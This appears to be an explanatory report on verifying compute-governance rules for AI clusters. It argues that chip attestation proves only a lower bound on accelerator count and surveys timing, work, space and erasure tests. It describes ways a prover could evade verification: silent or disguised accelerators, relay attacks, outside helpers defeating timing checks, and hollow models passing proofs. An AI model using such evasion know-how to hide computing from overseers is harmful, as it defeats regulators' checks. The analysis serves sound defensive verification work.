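# Undeclared accelerators and the problem of proving an upper limit on the size of an AI cluster

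## What does attestation tell an outsider about an AI cluster?

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, such as Google's TPU or NVIDIA's H100, a graphics processor (GPU) for data centres. To train a large model, a developer connects thousands of accelerators into a cluster so that they can work on one computing job. The size of the job is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual additions and multiplications, that the chips carry out. A single H100 running at 40% of its top speed would need about 800 years for a job of 10^25 FLOP.

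Governments care about that total because models trained with more computing tend to be more capable. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that the computing used in the largest training runs grew more than fourfold a year over the preceding decade, and that frontier developers typically used more than 100,000 H100s. The paper also argues that chips are a practical place to apply rules because they are physical objects, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms, and because only a few companies make advanced chips.

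Under a rule about training compute, the prover is the party that operates a cluster and makes claims about it, and the verifier is the party that checks those claims. They might be a company and its regulator, or two states that distrust each other. The prover hands over a list of its chips, and the verifier wants to know whether each entry is correct and whether the list is complete. Remote attestation helps the verifier check that the entries are correct. In this procedure, modern accelerators sign reports about their own identity and configuration, which the verifier can check from a distance.

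### One attestation, step by step

NVIDIA built attestation into the H100 for customers who rent chips in someone else's data center. Before sending confidential data, they want proof that the remote device is a genuine NVIDIA GPU in a secure state. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs how the H100 provides this proof, based on NVIDIA's software and reports from a real chip.

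Attestation starts in the factory, where NVIDIA burns a different secret key into fuses on each chip. Nobody can rewrite the key afterwards. The company also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to one of its GPUs. Anyone with the public key can check a signature, but only a holder of the secret key can make one. Every later step depends on this factory process. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), the Internet Engineering Task Force's attestation architecture, warns that an attacker who compromises the process can forge reports.

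When the chip starts up, it measures its firmware and configuration settings. Each measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the original changes. The chip derives a second key, the attestation key, from its fused secret and some of the firmware measurements, and signs the attestation key's certificate with the identity key.

The verifier then challenges the chip by sending it a nonce, an unpredictable number that the verifier has never used before. *EnclaveX* (2026), which describes a system for confidential AI, explains that the chip puts the nonce into its report with the measurements and signs the whole report with the attestation key. If the nonce in the report matches the one the verifier sent, the chip must have signed the report after the challenge, so an old report cannot pass for a new one. However, the match shows only that the signature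 is new. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a device may have collected the signed values much earlier, for instance at start-up.

An H100's report contains 64 measurement records and a block of data identifying the driver and firmware versions. To check it, the verifier follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key up to its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses an online NVIDIA service to check whether the company has revoked any of these certificates. It also fetches NVIDIA's signed reference values for those driver and firmware versions and compares them with the measurements. A single mismatch means the chip is not in the expected state.

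A verifier who completes these checks knows a good deal about one chip. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which lists what a verified result contains, has 31 detailed entries in its current version. They include the hardware model, a unique identifier, the firmware version, whether the chip accepts only approved firmware at start-up, and whether its debugging functions are off. No entry gives the number of other chips at the site.

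CENSUS, a security company in Athens, tried the procedure on Google's cloud with Intel processors and H100s. According to its paper *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), the core steps worked as expected, with two reservations. First, the GPU's report covers the GPU's firmware but not its driver, the software on the host machine that controls the GPU, so the verifier needs a separate attestation from the host's main processor. Second, the procedure relies heavily on trusting the manufacturers, because outsiders cannot check some of their firmware. A rival state may be unwilling to trust NVIDIA and Intel, even if a bank renting a few GPUs might.

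In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) think the security features in current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to be robust enough for verification between states. That is a serious problem, though better chips could in principle fix it. Undeclared accelerators would remain a problem even if every signature were unforgeable.

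### From one report to 3,000

Suppose the verifier challenges every chip on the prover's list and gets 3,000 valid reports, each with a different identifier. The identifiers rule out double counting, so the verifier now knows that at least 3,000 genuine accelerators exist, and that each answered recently and runs approved firmware.

The reports can also show some of how the chips are connected. Inside a large server, switch chips carry data between the GPUs, and they can sign reports too. A GPU's verified result can list its links to switches, and NVIDIA's *nvSwitch Claims* includes an optional entry for a switch's links to GPUs. A verifier can match the two lists to work out which attested GPUs connect to which attested switch. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* also covers attestation for several of the company's network cards and its sixth-generation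 NVLink switch. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that on NVIDIA's newer Blackwell systems, the hardware also encrypts the links between GPUs, and a remote party checks a report from the main processor as well as the GPU's own.

Birkholz and colleagues have a general model for this kind of assembly, which they call a composite device. Their example is a large network router in which each slot produces evidence about itself. A main slot gathers the evidence, adds a description of the layout and passes everything to the verifier. A cluster could work similarly, but the attestations of its parts are not yet as well integrated. CENSUS had to chain the processor's and the GPU's attestations by hand because the combined service did not work on Google's cloud at the time. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne,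 2025) calls the existing technologies a patchwork and proposes extending them to an entire data centre. The proposal adds tamper-evident cameras and verifiable access controls, which provide evidence about the building rather than the chips.

All of this evidence sets a lower bound on the size of the cluster. If N is the true number of accelerators, 3,000 valid reports show that N ≥ 3,000. Further reports can raise that bound, but they cannot establish an upper bound, such as N ≤ 3,200, because an accelerator that sends no report does not change the reports from the others.

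Chips that don't attest hardly matter for the uses that NVIDIA had in mind. A customer with confidential data sends it only to chips that pass attestation. A customer who has paid for 3,000 GPUs wants a lower bound, to prove that the provider has at least that many. But a verifier enforcing a ceiling on computing worries about the chips that don't attest.

### A site that declares 3,000 chips

How much could silent chips matter? Training compute follows from a simple formula:

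C = N × P × u × t

Here C is the total in FLOP, N is the number of chips, P is the peak speed of one chip, u is utilisation (the share of that peak the job achieves) and t is the running time in seconds.

A hypothetical site declares 3,000 H100-class chips, each with an assumed peak of 0.99 petaFLOP per second (a petaFLOP is 10^15 operations). At 40% utilisation over a 90-day run, or about 7.8 million seconds, each chip performs about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP and the whole site about 9.2 × 10^24. If a rule forbids training runs above 10^25 FLOP, the declared run complies, at roughly 8% below the limit.

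At the same speed and over the same period, a run would cross the limit with 3,248 chips, so about 250 undeclared chips would make a legal run illegal. Attestation has shown the verifier that N ≥ 3,000, but the rule requires N ≤ 3,247. Any method that fills this gap must distinguish a site with 3,000 chips from one with 3,250, so an estimate that could be off by 10% would be of little use.

The declared count in this example is deliberately close to the limit. If the site had declared 1,500 chips, the prover would have to more than double the cluster to break the rule, and a much cruder check would work. The number of hidden chips needed to break the rule also depends on their type. Analysts often convert mixed hardware into H100-equivalents, and if the hidden chips were twice as fast as an H100, about 125 would be enough.

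The verifier also needs more than an upper bound on chips. Even without extra hardware, the declared 3,000 chips would cross the limit if they ran at 43.3% utilisation instead of the claimed 40%, or if the run lasted a little over 97 days instead of 90. At full utilisation for 90 days, they could perform 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the limit, so somebody has to check the 40% claim. Compute accounting means checking that the declared work explains all the computing that the declared machines could have done.

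### Known sites and hidden sites

Baker and colleagues offer a way to keep these problems apart. They start from the goal of verifying that all large-scale AI computing follows the rules, and break it down into claims that would together guarantee it. Applied to the 3,000-chip site, their subgoals look like this:

| Subgoal | What the verifier must establish | At the example site |
| --- | --- | --- |
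| 1.A | Declared uses are described accurately | The 3,000 chips ran the training job that the prover describes |
| 1.B | Declared uses comply with the rules | The job as described stays below 10^25 FLOP |
| 2.A | Declared clusters have no undeclared large-scale uses | The 3,000 chips did not do other work on the side |
| 2.B.1 | Known data centres contain no undeclared clusters | The building holds no further accelerators |
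| 2.B.2 | No undeclared clusters stand elsewhere | The prover has no secret second site |

Subgoals 1.A and 1.B concern what the prover has declared, and the rest concern completeness. A prover who wants to cheat will look for the weakest check, so a verification regime is roughly as strong as the subgoal it handles worst. This is a problem for a scheme that relies on attestation alone. Baker and colleagues discuss a much more ambitious form of attestation, in which chips sign certificates recording which code and data produced a model. They conclude that even if this worked, it would serve 1.A, 1.B and 2.A but would not address undeclared clusters.

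The 250 extra chips at the example site formally belong under 2.B.1, since they are undeclared hardware in a known building, but they also affect what the declared chips are doing. If the extra chips join the same training job, the 3,000 declared chips are running part of a bigger job than the one the prover described. A verifier who audited only the declared machines might account for every hour of their time and still miss the violation, because the extra FLOP came from the undeclared chips. A known building at least gives the verifier an address, doors and a power supply to work with, whereas the verifier must first find out that a secret second site exists.

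A hidden group of 250 chips is also far below what Baker and colleagues mean by "large-scale", which is thousands of high-end chips running for several months. The example site itself only just reaches that scale. They recognise that small violations under different subgoals could add up to a large one, and they suggest a buffer, such as halving the threshold for each subgoal, but half of "thousands" is still far more than 250. For a site this close to a limit, the verifier would have to work out the tolerance from the remaining margin and divide it among all the ways of using up that margin. For example, 125 undeclared chips and a utilisation of 41.6% instead of the declared 40% would together take the run past 10^25 FLOP, although neither would alone.

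## Why can reports from some chips not show that no others are attached?

Call the set of declared chips D, and let H be a set of extra chips that never answer the verifier. The verifier has to distinguish a prover that owns only D from a prover that owns both D and H. A short proof shows that reports from D alone can't do this:

1. The verifier sends challenges, collects replies, and then accepts or rejects the prover's claim that D is everything. Its decision depends only on these messages and on random numbers of its own, such as the nonces.
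2. If the prover owns only D, the claim is true, and a usable verifier must accept it.
3. If the prover also owns H and keeps it silent, the chips in D still hold the same keys, run the same firmware and receive the same challenges. They can therefore send exactly the same replies.
4. Since the messages are the same, the verifier has to reach the same decision. It accepts, although the claim is now false.

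The verifier could avoid accepting a cluster with undeclared chips only by rejecting honest provers too. The argument holds for any number of undeclared chips, so the reports don't support even a loose upper bound. They would look the same with 250 extra chips as with 250,000. Better cryptography wouldn't change this, because the proof already assumes that nobody can forge a signature. Asking more questions wouldn't help either. As long as all the messages so far match, the verifier's next challenge will be the same with or without undeclared chips, and the prover can give the same reply.

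Reports can still prove a lower bound on the number of chips, because a prover can imitate a smaller cluster but not a larger one. A prover with 3,250 chips can behave like one with 3,000 by leaving 250 of them silent, but a prover with 2,900 would be 100 signatures short.

In practice H might leave a slight trace. Let ε be the largest difference that H makes to the probability of anything the verifier could observe. Then:

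P(accept, with D and H) ≥ P(accept, with D only) − ε

Suppose the verifier accepts an honest site 99% of the time, and ε is 0.05. It will then accept a site with hidden chips at least 94% of the time, however it analyses the messages. To catch most violations, it needs evidence that H strongly affects.

### What the proof assumes

The proof rests on three assumptions:

- The verifier sees only messages.
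- H need not speak.
- The chips in D cannot recognise H, so nothing about H finds its way into their reports.

An inspector who walks through the building or reads the electricity meter has evidence beyond the chips' messages. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a catalogue of possible checks, treats counting chips and looking for undeclared ones as separate tasks. Inspectors would use unique identifiers to confirm that the right chips are present. They would then look for undeclared chips by comparing the site's power draw with the draw expected from the declared hardware. The proof also does not account for how long the replies take or how much computing they require, which some other protocols try to use.

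The assumption that the accelerators in H need not send reports holds for ordinary accelerators, which can do arithmetic without contacting anyone. O'Gara and colleagues discuss chips that would need a new licence from a regulator after a set amount of work, so their owner would eventually have to contact the regulator. But this requirement would apply only to governed accelerators, and H may consist of ungoverned ones.

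The remaining assumption, that D cannot recognise H, is the easiest to doubt, because data must pass between them if H helps with D's training job.

### What can a declared chip see?

An attested chip could report what it is connected to. If every attested device truthfully listed all its links, and every link led to another attested device, the network would be closed. No other device could belong to it, and the verifier could count its accelerators exactly. The prover might own more chips, but they would have to work separately from that network.

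Real clusters don't meet these conditions, partly because current reports leave out many links. The optional lists in NVIDIA's reports cover only the links between GPUs and NVSwitches, the switch chips inside a server. An undeclared GPU on an attested switch should appear in these lists as a link without a matching report, so the declared devices' reports can reveal H within that small network. But the lists omit a GPU's connection to its host's main processor and the host's connection to the wider data centre.

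Adding reports from processors, network cards and switches would help only a little, because each device has information about only part of the cluster. According to O'Gara and colleagues, a server's processor has information about its local connections and network interfaces but may have none about the layout of the whole cluster. Network cards and switches receive information only about the devices directly connected to them. A declared GPU therefore cannot detect an accelerator several links away on its own.

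Cluster management software can cover more of a cluster than a single chip can, but it depends on cooperation. *Topology-Aware Data Movement for Disaggregated GPU Inference* (2026) describes TopKV, a program that maps a cluster by probing the links inside machines, reading labels that describe each machine's GPUs, and recording what worker processes report about their own hardware when they register. This suits an operator who wants to use every GPU, but a machine that never registers and carries no label would be missing from the map. O'Gara and colleagues also doubt that a regulator could require management software without giving operators cheap ways to tamper with it. Data centres also mix equipment from several suppliers, whose management tools may differ.

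The other obstacle is that a cluster needs ordinary machines, such as storage for training data and saved copies of the model, and hosts that send it instructions. An undeclared accelerator may be connected through one of these machines. The declared chip would then truthfully report a link to a host, a storage unit or a network device, and the verifier would learn nothing about the accelerator behind it. If the verifier requires that machine to attest as well, it must then check the machine's own links in the same way, and so on until it reaches a boundary that it can check by other means.

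A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would at least reduce the number of such machines. Its parties would aim to avoid keeping AI chips in the same declared facilities as other computer hardware, unless that hardware is ancillary. Unrelated web servers, for example, would have to be moved elsewhere. But storage and network equipment presumably counts as ancillary, so the verifier would still have to account for it.

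Traffic to declared chips could also reveal H. If H contributes to D's training job, D receives data that it wouldn't receive in an honest run, and a full record of D's communications would show the difference. Baker and colleagues propose devices outside the chips that would log these communications, so that the verifier can compare them with what the declared work should produce. They count this as a check on the declared work and on undeclared work by known clusters (subgoals 1.A and 2.A). Today's attestation reports cover firmware and settings and contain no such record. If H runs a separate job, it sends nothing to D, so even a perfect log of D's traffic would be the same with or without H.

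### Fake chips and disguised chips

Discussions of whether a prover could "emulate" hardware can mix up two kinds of deception, which push the count in opposite directions.

Software that poses as a genuine chip inflates the count. A cloud company that has sold access to 3,000 GPUs but owns only 2,500 might want software to imitate the missing 500. Manufacturer keys can stop this, because a program can't produce a valid signature without a secret key from a real chip. It may also be possible to detect fake chips without the manufacturer's help. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) identify individual GPUs by tiny differences in the timing of their memory.

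An accelerator disguised as another kind of device is left out of the count. For example, a box of accelerators could look like a storage unit to the rest of the network. It wouldn't need a forged signature, because nobody expects a storage unit to sign as a GPU. A manufacturer's key lets an H100 prove that it is an H100, but doesn't force it to do so. The key also doesn't give the owner of a real storage unit a way to prove that there is no H100 inside. Even if the network card at the front of the box attests, its report describes only the card.

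The verifier could respond by treating every device without a valid report as a possible accelerator. This rule is safe, but the verifier would again reject honest sites unless they could prove that all of their ordinary equipment was ordinary.

Stronger keys and better protection against tampering are worth having because they make the lower bound on a cluster's size more reliable. But even a perfect defence against fake chips would do little to help a regulator enforce an upper limit.

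### A full server and a full rack

Attestation can establish a maximum in one case, when the verifier knows how many accelerators a machine is built to hold and can check that the machine contains exactly that many.

NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* shows an attestation check on a server with eight H100s and four NVSwitches. The program first counts the GPUs and switches that the machine detects, and checks that each has the right security settings. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture*, the program then collects signed evidence from the GPUs, and moves on to the switches only if the GPUs pass. If the switches pass too, it compares the connections between the devices with the expected configuration. In the worked example, the eight GPUs respond to one new nonce and the four switches respond to another, and all the checks succeed.

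NVIDIA has a practical reason to care about the complete set of GPUs and switches. It says encrypting all data between GPUs can slow some workloads, so this mode treats the links inside the server as trusted and leaves the data on them unencrypted. An unknown device on those links might be able to read a customer's secrets. NVIDIA's *Quick Start Guide* therefore requires all eight GPUs and all four switches to belong to a single customer.

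The result establishes a real upper bound of eight GPUs on this server's internal network. The bound depends on knowing how NVIDIA builds the server and checking that the connections match that design. By contrast, Intel offers an attestation service that accepts up to eight NVIDIA GPUs per request and returns an overall result with details for each device. Here, eight is only the maximum size of a request, and a successful result applies only to the GPUs included in it.

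The site that declares 3,000 H100s would have 375 eight-GPU servers, and all of them could pass the full check. The prover could add 31 undeclared servers, or 248 GPUs, bringing the total to 3,248, just enough to push the 90-day run over 10^25 FLOP. Each declared server would still contain eight GPUs and four switches in the expected arrangement, so none of the 375 results would have to change.

In larger machines, a single security boundary can enclose more chips. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 appeared at the CES trade show in 2026, and VentureBeat describes it as the first rack-scale platform with confidential computing across processors, GPUs and the links between them. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a single security domain that covers the rack's 72 GPUs, 36 main processors and internal connections. One check on a known set of 72 GPUs is more convenient for a verifier than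 nine checks on sets of eight.

A report that one rack is complete still doesn't show whether there is another rack. NVIDIA connects these racks to one another over InfiniBand or Ethernet data-centre networks, so another rack is just another device on the network. The company is working with Noetra on a site in Japan with 27,500 Rubin GPUs and 13,750 Vera processors, equivalent to about 382 racks. If every rack there passed as complete, the reports wouldn't show whether the site had a 383rd. Hiding one rack may also be easier than hiding 31 servers. A single extra rack would put the 3,000-chip site over the limit if each of the rack's 72 GPUs contributed 3.5 times as much computing as an H100.

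A verifier can spot a missing report more easily on a single tray of a rack than across a whole data centre. In NVIDIA's GB200 rack system, switch trays connect the GPUs. NVIDIA lists the components in a switch tray that can sign measurements, including the management controller, a processor and two NVSwitches. The management controller gathers most of these measurements and passes them to the outside verifier. It can't forge a component's signature, but it could fail to pass one on. The verifier would notice the gap because it knows which components the tray should contain. For a whole data centre, it has no standard parts list and must rely on the one the prover provides.

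### Attesting a whole cluster

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) argues that it would be useful to verify which AI chips belong to the same cluster, since many methods for checking a training job rely on knowing which chips take part. The paper leaves open how remote attestation could work for disaggregated machines, whose processors, memory and accelerators may sit in separate boxes on a network, and for clusters that mix different kinds of device. It names as possible starting points Caliptra and OpenTitan, two projects that develop designs for the trusted component that holds a device's keys.

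O'Gara and colleagues similarly warn that the prover can report selectively unless the verifier knows how the cluster is configured and which devices it includes. They ask how to identify mixed devices securely, and how to combine attestation of single devices into one system that verifies and controls the number of connected accelerators. Operators of large clusters regularly replace failed chips and network equipment, so the expected configuration keeps changing, and any solution must let the verifier tell a replacement from an addition.

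Reuel and colleagues noted that most confidential-computing systems did not yet work across several accelerators. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 governance mechanisms, repeats this point, but NVIDIA's products have made it out of date. NVIDIA has released its multi-GPU mode for general use on eight-GPU H100 and H200 systems, and the attestation covers the configuration of both GPUs and switches. Ansari's broader concern still stands, because frontier training runs use far more accelerators than one server or rack contains.

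In the abstract of a June 2026 conference talk, NVIDIA engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) present a way to extend confidential computing over several machines, but say that attesting dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one trusted system is a challenge. The remaining problems they list include inconsistent implementations across the industry, gaps in the standards for attestation policies, and the difficulty of binding separate components together. Binding is needed to guard against relay attacks, in which a device forwards the verifier's challenge to a genuine chip somewhere else and returns that chip's answer. Solving the binding problem would let the verifier confirm that a set of reports comes from the parts of one machine, but the verifier would still need another way to find out whether the prover had more machines.

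Mixed hardware is likely to remain harder to verify than a single vendor's rack. NVIDIA can specify the contents of its own rack and issue keys for the parts. But a cluster may combine accelerators from several companies with older servers and storage from others, and no single manufacturer can specify the complete set. A common attestation format would let the verifier read all of their reports, but the count would still miss any machine that sends no report.

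The same limit applies to software that monitors what chips are doing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses extending the classifiers that AI companies already use to monitor how their models are used, so that they also detect prohibited AI research. Running a model takes relatively few chips, so this method would give high confidence only if it covered virtually all of the relevant clusters. According to the paper, adding research to the list of prohibited uses would probably be fairly easy, but proving to outside inspectors that the monitoring is comprehensive would probably be very hard.

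## Could another kind of protocol certify absence?

Besides asking for signatures, a verifier could require the prover's chips to solve a hard problem, fill their memory with random data, or answer within a few milliseconds. The proof that silent chips leave no trace in the reports considered only messages, so it leaves open whether the verifier could learn more from the time and effort these tasks require.

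The proof extends to other protocols that test a prover's resources. Adding 250 chips to a site doesn't slow down the original 3,000 or shrink their memory, so the prover can keep the extra chips out of any test and still pass. On its own, such a test can show only that the prover has at least a certain amount of resources. To establish an upper limit, the verifier needs some other fact about the site or the world.

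### Proofs of work and space

Dwork and Naor, in *Pricing via processing or combatting junk mail* (1992), proposed that anyone who wants to use a shared resource should first compute a moderately hard function. This would burden a spammer sending millions of emails while hardly affecting someone sending a few. Komargodski, Schen and Weinstein (2025), in *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication*, describe a simple version from 1997 called Hashcash. The verifier sends a random string, and the prover searches for a second string such that the hash of the two strings combined starts with a set number of zeros. The only known method is trial and error, so if 40 binary zeros are required, the prover needs about a trillion attempts on average. The verifier can check the answer by computing one hash.

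*Proofs of Work and Bread Pudding Protocols* (Jakobsson and Juels, 1999) defines a proof of work as (w, p)-hard if a prover who performs at most w steps during the protocol convinces the verifier with probability at most p, plus a negligible amount. If p is tiny and the prover succeeds, it almost certainly performed more than w steps. The paper also defines an upper bound on how much work is enough to pass, but this does not limit how much the prover could do in total.

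The challenge must be unpredictable, or the prover could spend months preparing the answer. To convert steps into a number of chips, the verifier must also know what hardware the prover is using. Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues note in *Proofs of Space* (2015) that dedicated hardware can solve such puzzles at a tiny fraction of the usual cost.

Their own protocol tests disk space instead. The verifier sends the prover a short description of a hash function, because it would be impractical to send a random 100 GB file and later ask for a few bits of it. The prover uses the function to label the points of a large graph, where each point's label is a hash of the labels of the points that lead to it. The prover stores the labels and returns a short fingerprint of them. Later the verifier asks for a few randomly chosen labels and checks them against the fingerprint.

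A prover who has deleted the file must rebuild it before each check. Under idealised assumptions about the hash function, Dziembowski and colleagues prove that a cheating prover needs either storage or computing time roughly proportional to the size of the file. This again establishes only a minimum, because a site that proves it has dedicated a petabyte could have another petabyte unused.

### Useful work

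These puzzles take resources away from the prover's real work, which would be a heavy price at a site built for AI training. Dwork and Naor already hoped for a puzzle whose solution served some other purpose. Komargodski and colleagues offer one based on matrix multiplication, the operation that dominates AI computing:

1. The verifier supplies a random seed.
2. The prover wants to multiply two matrices of its own, A and B. It uses the seed and the matrices to generate two noise matrices, E and F.
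3. It computes (A + E)(B + F) in small blocks, and derives its proof from the intermediate results.
4. It subtracts the effect of the noise to recover the product AB.

If the noise were completely random, an honest prover would need two more full multiplications to remove it, and so would do three times the work of a cheat who wanted only the proof. Komargodski and colleagues instead use noise with a simple structure (low rank), which takes little computation to remove. But a cheat could then choose A and B to be all zeros and find the final product with little work. To prevent this, they base the proof on the intermediate results, which should force the prover to do the whole calculation. The extra computation becomes negligible for large matrices. It is still a conjecture that no significant shortcut exists, based on the presumed difficulty of a problem in linear algebra.

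*SEDULity* (2025) takes a related approach to training, inserting pseudo-random values into stochastic gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights. This would be useful to a governance regime because the operator of 3,000 chips could show that they were working throughout a 90-day run with little interruption. However, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, point out that proofs of useful work give lower bounds on the declared work only. Bitcoin can rely on lower bounds because miners earn rewards for the work they show, whereas a prover who wants to exceed a ceiling has an incentive to hide work.

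### Testing many identities at once

A verifier that distrusts the manufacturers' keys can instead use timed puzzles to check that 3,000 claimed chips are separate. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur considers a network in which one computer pretends to be many. The verifier sends every claimed identity a different puzzle at the same moment and accepts only those that answer in time. If each puzzle uses the full capacity of a basic machine, one such machine can't solve two by the deadline. Douceur describes similar tests of storage and communication.

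The test has two weaknesses. A computer with ten times the resources of the weakest permitted machine can pass as ten machines. And if the verifier tests identities one after another, a single computer can pass as any number of them by reusing the same resources each time. Storage is a partial exception, since the verifier can keep the space occupied by repeatedly asking for pieces of the data.

Letting accepted machines vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem either. An attacker with enough accepted identities can use them to vouch for any number of false ones. Douceur concludes that without a trusted authority, a large network can't prevent this attack under realistic conditions. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, other researchers still suggest resource tests, but to discourage attackers rather than stop them.

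For AI chips, the manufacturer already acts as something like a trusted authority. More importantly, Douceur's attacker inflates the count, whereas a prover hiding accelerators lowers it, and the test can't make the prover present an identity for every chip. Douceur's point about simultaneous testing still applies. If the verifier tests 3,000 chips in batches of 100, the other 2,900 can do other work or help the chips being tested.

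### Timing the reply

In some protocols a late answer counts as a wrong one. Pioneer, which Seshadri, Luk and colleagues, in *Pioneer* (2005), built for an Intel Pentium processor, checks that a computer is running the right code:

1. The verifier sends a random number and starts a clock.
2. A small program on the computer calculates a checksum of its own instructions, using that number, and sends it back.
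3. The verifier checks both the value and the time taken. Any tampering with the program should change the checksum or delay it noticeably.
4. The program then sends a hash of the software that the verifier actually cares about, and starts that software.

If everything matches, the verifier knows that the right software started and that no malicious program interfered. But it must know the processor model, clock speed and memory delay to judge what counts as late. It must also know that the computer is not in contact with a faster one that could calculate the checksum for it. Seshadri and colleagues suggest connecting the computer directly to the verifier with a cable, provided the computer has no other wired connection. A later article on the method, *Externally Verifiable Code Execution*, says that Pioneer can't be used over an untrusted network such as the Internet.

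This no-helper assumption is a serious problem for a verifier looking for undeclared accelerators, because any such accelerator connected to the cluster could be a helper. The verifier would have to assume something close to what it wants to prove.

In *SAGE*, Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to GPUs. Their checksum program used 99% of the peak performance of an NVIDIA A100, leaving almost no capacity for other computation. It took 0.4941 seconds on average, and they set the alarm at 0.4964 seconds. When they added a single instruction to the program's loop, even the fastest run took 0.4966 seconds, just long enough to trigger the alarm.

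The test by Ivanov and colleagues is impressively precise for one GPU, but it depends on knowing what other hardware is nearby. They assume that the verifier runs on the same machine, inside a protected part of an Intel processor, and knows the GPU's exact configuration. If the machine contains several GPUs, they would start with the fastest and keep each one under control while moving on to the next, so the verifier must know which GPUs are there. They rely on network delay to expose helpers on other machines, and suggest making the test sensitive enough to detect that delay. In the published experiment, the alarm threshold was 2.3 milliseconds above the average time. Light could reach a machine 345 km away and return in that time, so a verifier worried about helpers in the same building would need a much finer test.

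Distance bounding uses the speed of light directly. The verifier sends a random bit, and the device immediately returns a bit that depends on the challenge and a secret key. They repeat this many times, so that lucky guesses soon run out. If the slowest accepted exchange takes Δt seconds and c is the speed of light, the device's distance d satisfies:

d ≤ c × Δt / 2

A device that replies within a microsecond is at most 150 metres away. Processing time makes the device seem further away than it is, so the limit still holds. The main assumption is that the secret key hasn't left the chip, since a copy could answer from somewhere closer.

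Timing a chip's reply to a challenge could be useful against relay attacks, because it would show that the chip answering is at the declared site and not in another city. It puts an upper bound on that chip's distance but not on the number of chips, because the verifier can't time a reply from a chip that doesn't send one, even if that chip is in the next rack.

### Filling a known memory

Proofs of secure erasure come closest to what the verifier wants, because they prove that something is absent. Suppose a device has exactly N bits of memory. In Perito and Tsudik's scheme, which Dziembowski and colleagues summarise, the verifier sends the device a random file of N bits. The device must return a hash that it can compute only by holding the whole file. If it succeeds, it has no room left for its old contents, so it must have erased them.

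An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the verifier would have to send 240 terabytes to fill 3,000 of them. Later schemes avoid this transfer by having the device generate the data itself, using graphs similar to those in proofs of space. A verifier could use a test like this before an inspection to clear any undeclared model from the declared chips' memory.

The proof works because the verifier knows N and can be sure the device has no other storage. If a spare disk is attached, the old data can survive on it while the declared memory passes the test. A verifier who fills the memory of D therefore learns nothing about the memory of H.

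### Proving that the declared job ran

Two other methods check what was computed. In a zero-knowledge proof, the prover shows that a specified calculation produced a specified result, without revealing confidential inputs such as a model's weights. In proof-of-learning, the prover saves intermediate versions of a model during training and records the data used at each step. The verifier repeats some of the steps and checks that they lead from one saved version to the next. This requires trustworthy machines, and Baker and colleagues list small, mutually secured clusters among the things verification developers still need to build.

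Kimpson and colleagues group these methods with proofs of useful work, as ways of confirming that declared work ran. But they report that a "hollow" model can pass zero-knowledge proofs of inference (running a trained model) with little computation, so a valid proof doesn't always mean that a large computation took place. In their analysis, the declared work sets the smallest total consistent with the evidence, and the largest total includes whatever hidden work the verifier can't rule out. Even a perfect proof for the declared model would settle only the lower figure, because the prover could train a second model on other chips and never submit it for checking.

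### Three thousand busy chips

Suppose the verifier combines the best of these tests at the site with 3,000 declared H100-class chips, sending every declared chip a fresh challenge at the same moment. The challenges last ten minutes, fill all the memory and need 99% of the chips' combined peak speed, so they take about 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP in total. All the answers arrive on time.

If no outside machine helped, the declared chips had at most 1% of their capacity left, equivalent to 30 chips. But 250 undeclared chips could have performed up to 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP of other work during the same ten minutes without changing any of the answers. If the undeclared chips could help with the challenge, the verifier's conclusion about the declared chips would also be weaker, because the site as a whole would have spare capacity equivalent to 280 chips, and some of it might be on declared hardware.

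A verifier could make the challenge harder until the site fails, but this would measure the site's maximum capacity only if the operator tried its best to pass. A site with exactly 3,000 chips would fail as soon as the challenge required 3,001. A site with 3,250 could pass that challenge, but its operator would have an incentive to fail deliberately to hide the extra chips.

Extending the challenge over the whole 90 days doesn't help either. An ordinary puzzle would leave no time for the declared training job. Proofs of useful work would avoid that conflict, and could in principle confirm all of the declared training. But adding the 250 undeclared chips would still push the run over the limit.

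### When absence becomes provable

A lower bound on one quantity can become an upper bound on another if the verifier knows the total. Let K be the largest number of chips that the prover could possibly have, and W the number that the verifier has accounted for. Then the number of undeclared chips, U, satisfies:

U ≤ K − W

Secure erasure applies the same subtraction to memory, with a known N in place of K. For the example site, suppose reliable evidence shows that the prover can't have more than 3,200 chips. With 3,000 accounted for, at most 200 remain, and even if all of them joined the 90-day run, it would stay below the 3,247 chips that the limit allows. But if the estimate of K could be 2% too low, the prover could have up to 3,264 chips, and the evidence would no longer rule out a violation. Attestation and resource tests can improve W, but K has to come from other evidence, such as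 records of how many chips exist and who owns them.

A closed physical boundary is another way to get a total. Pioneer's cable creates a very small one, around a single computer that can communicate only with the verifier. To create one around a data centre, the verifier would have to establish that no undeclared accelerators are inside and that no data reaches accelerators outside without its knowledge. Such a boundary would also justify the no-helper assumption, so timing and memory tests inside it would be much stronger evidence. But it could certify absence only within that boundary, so a second, unconnected site would need separate evidence.

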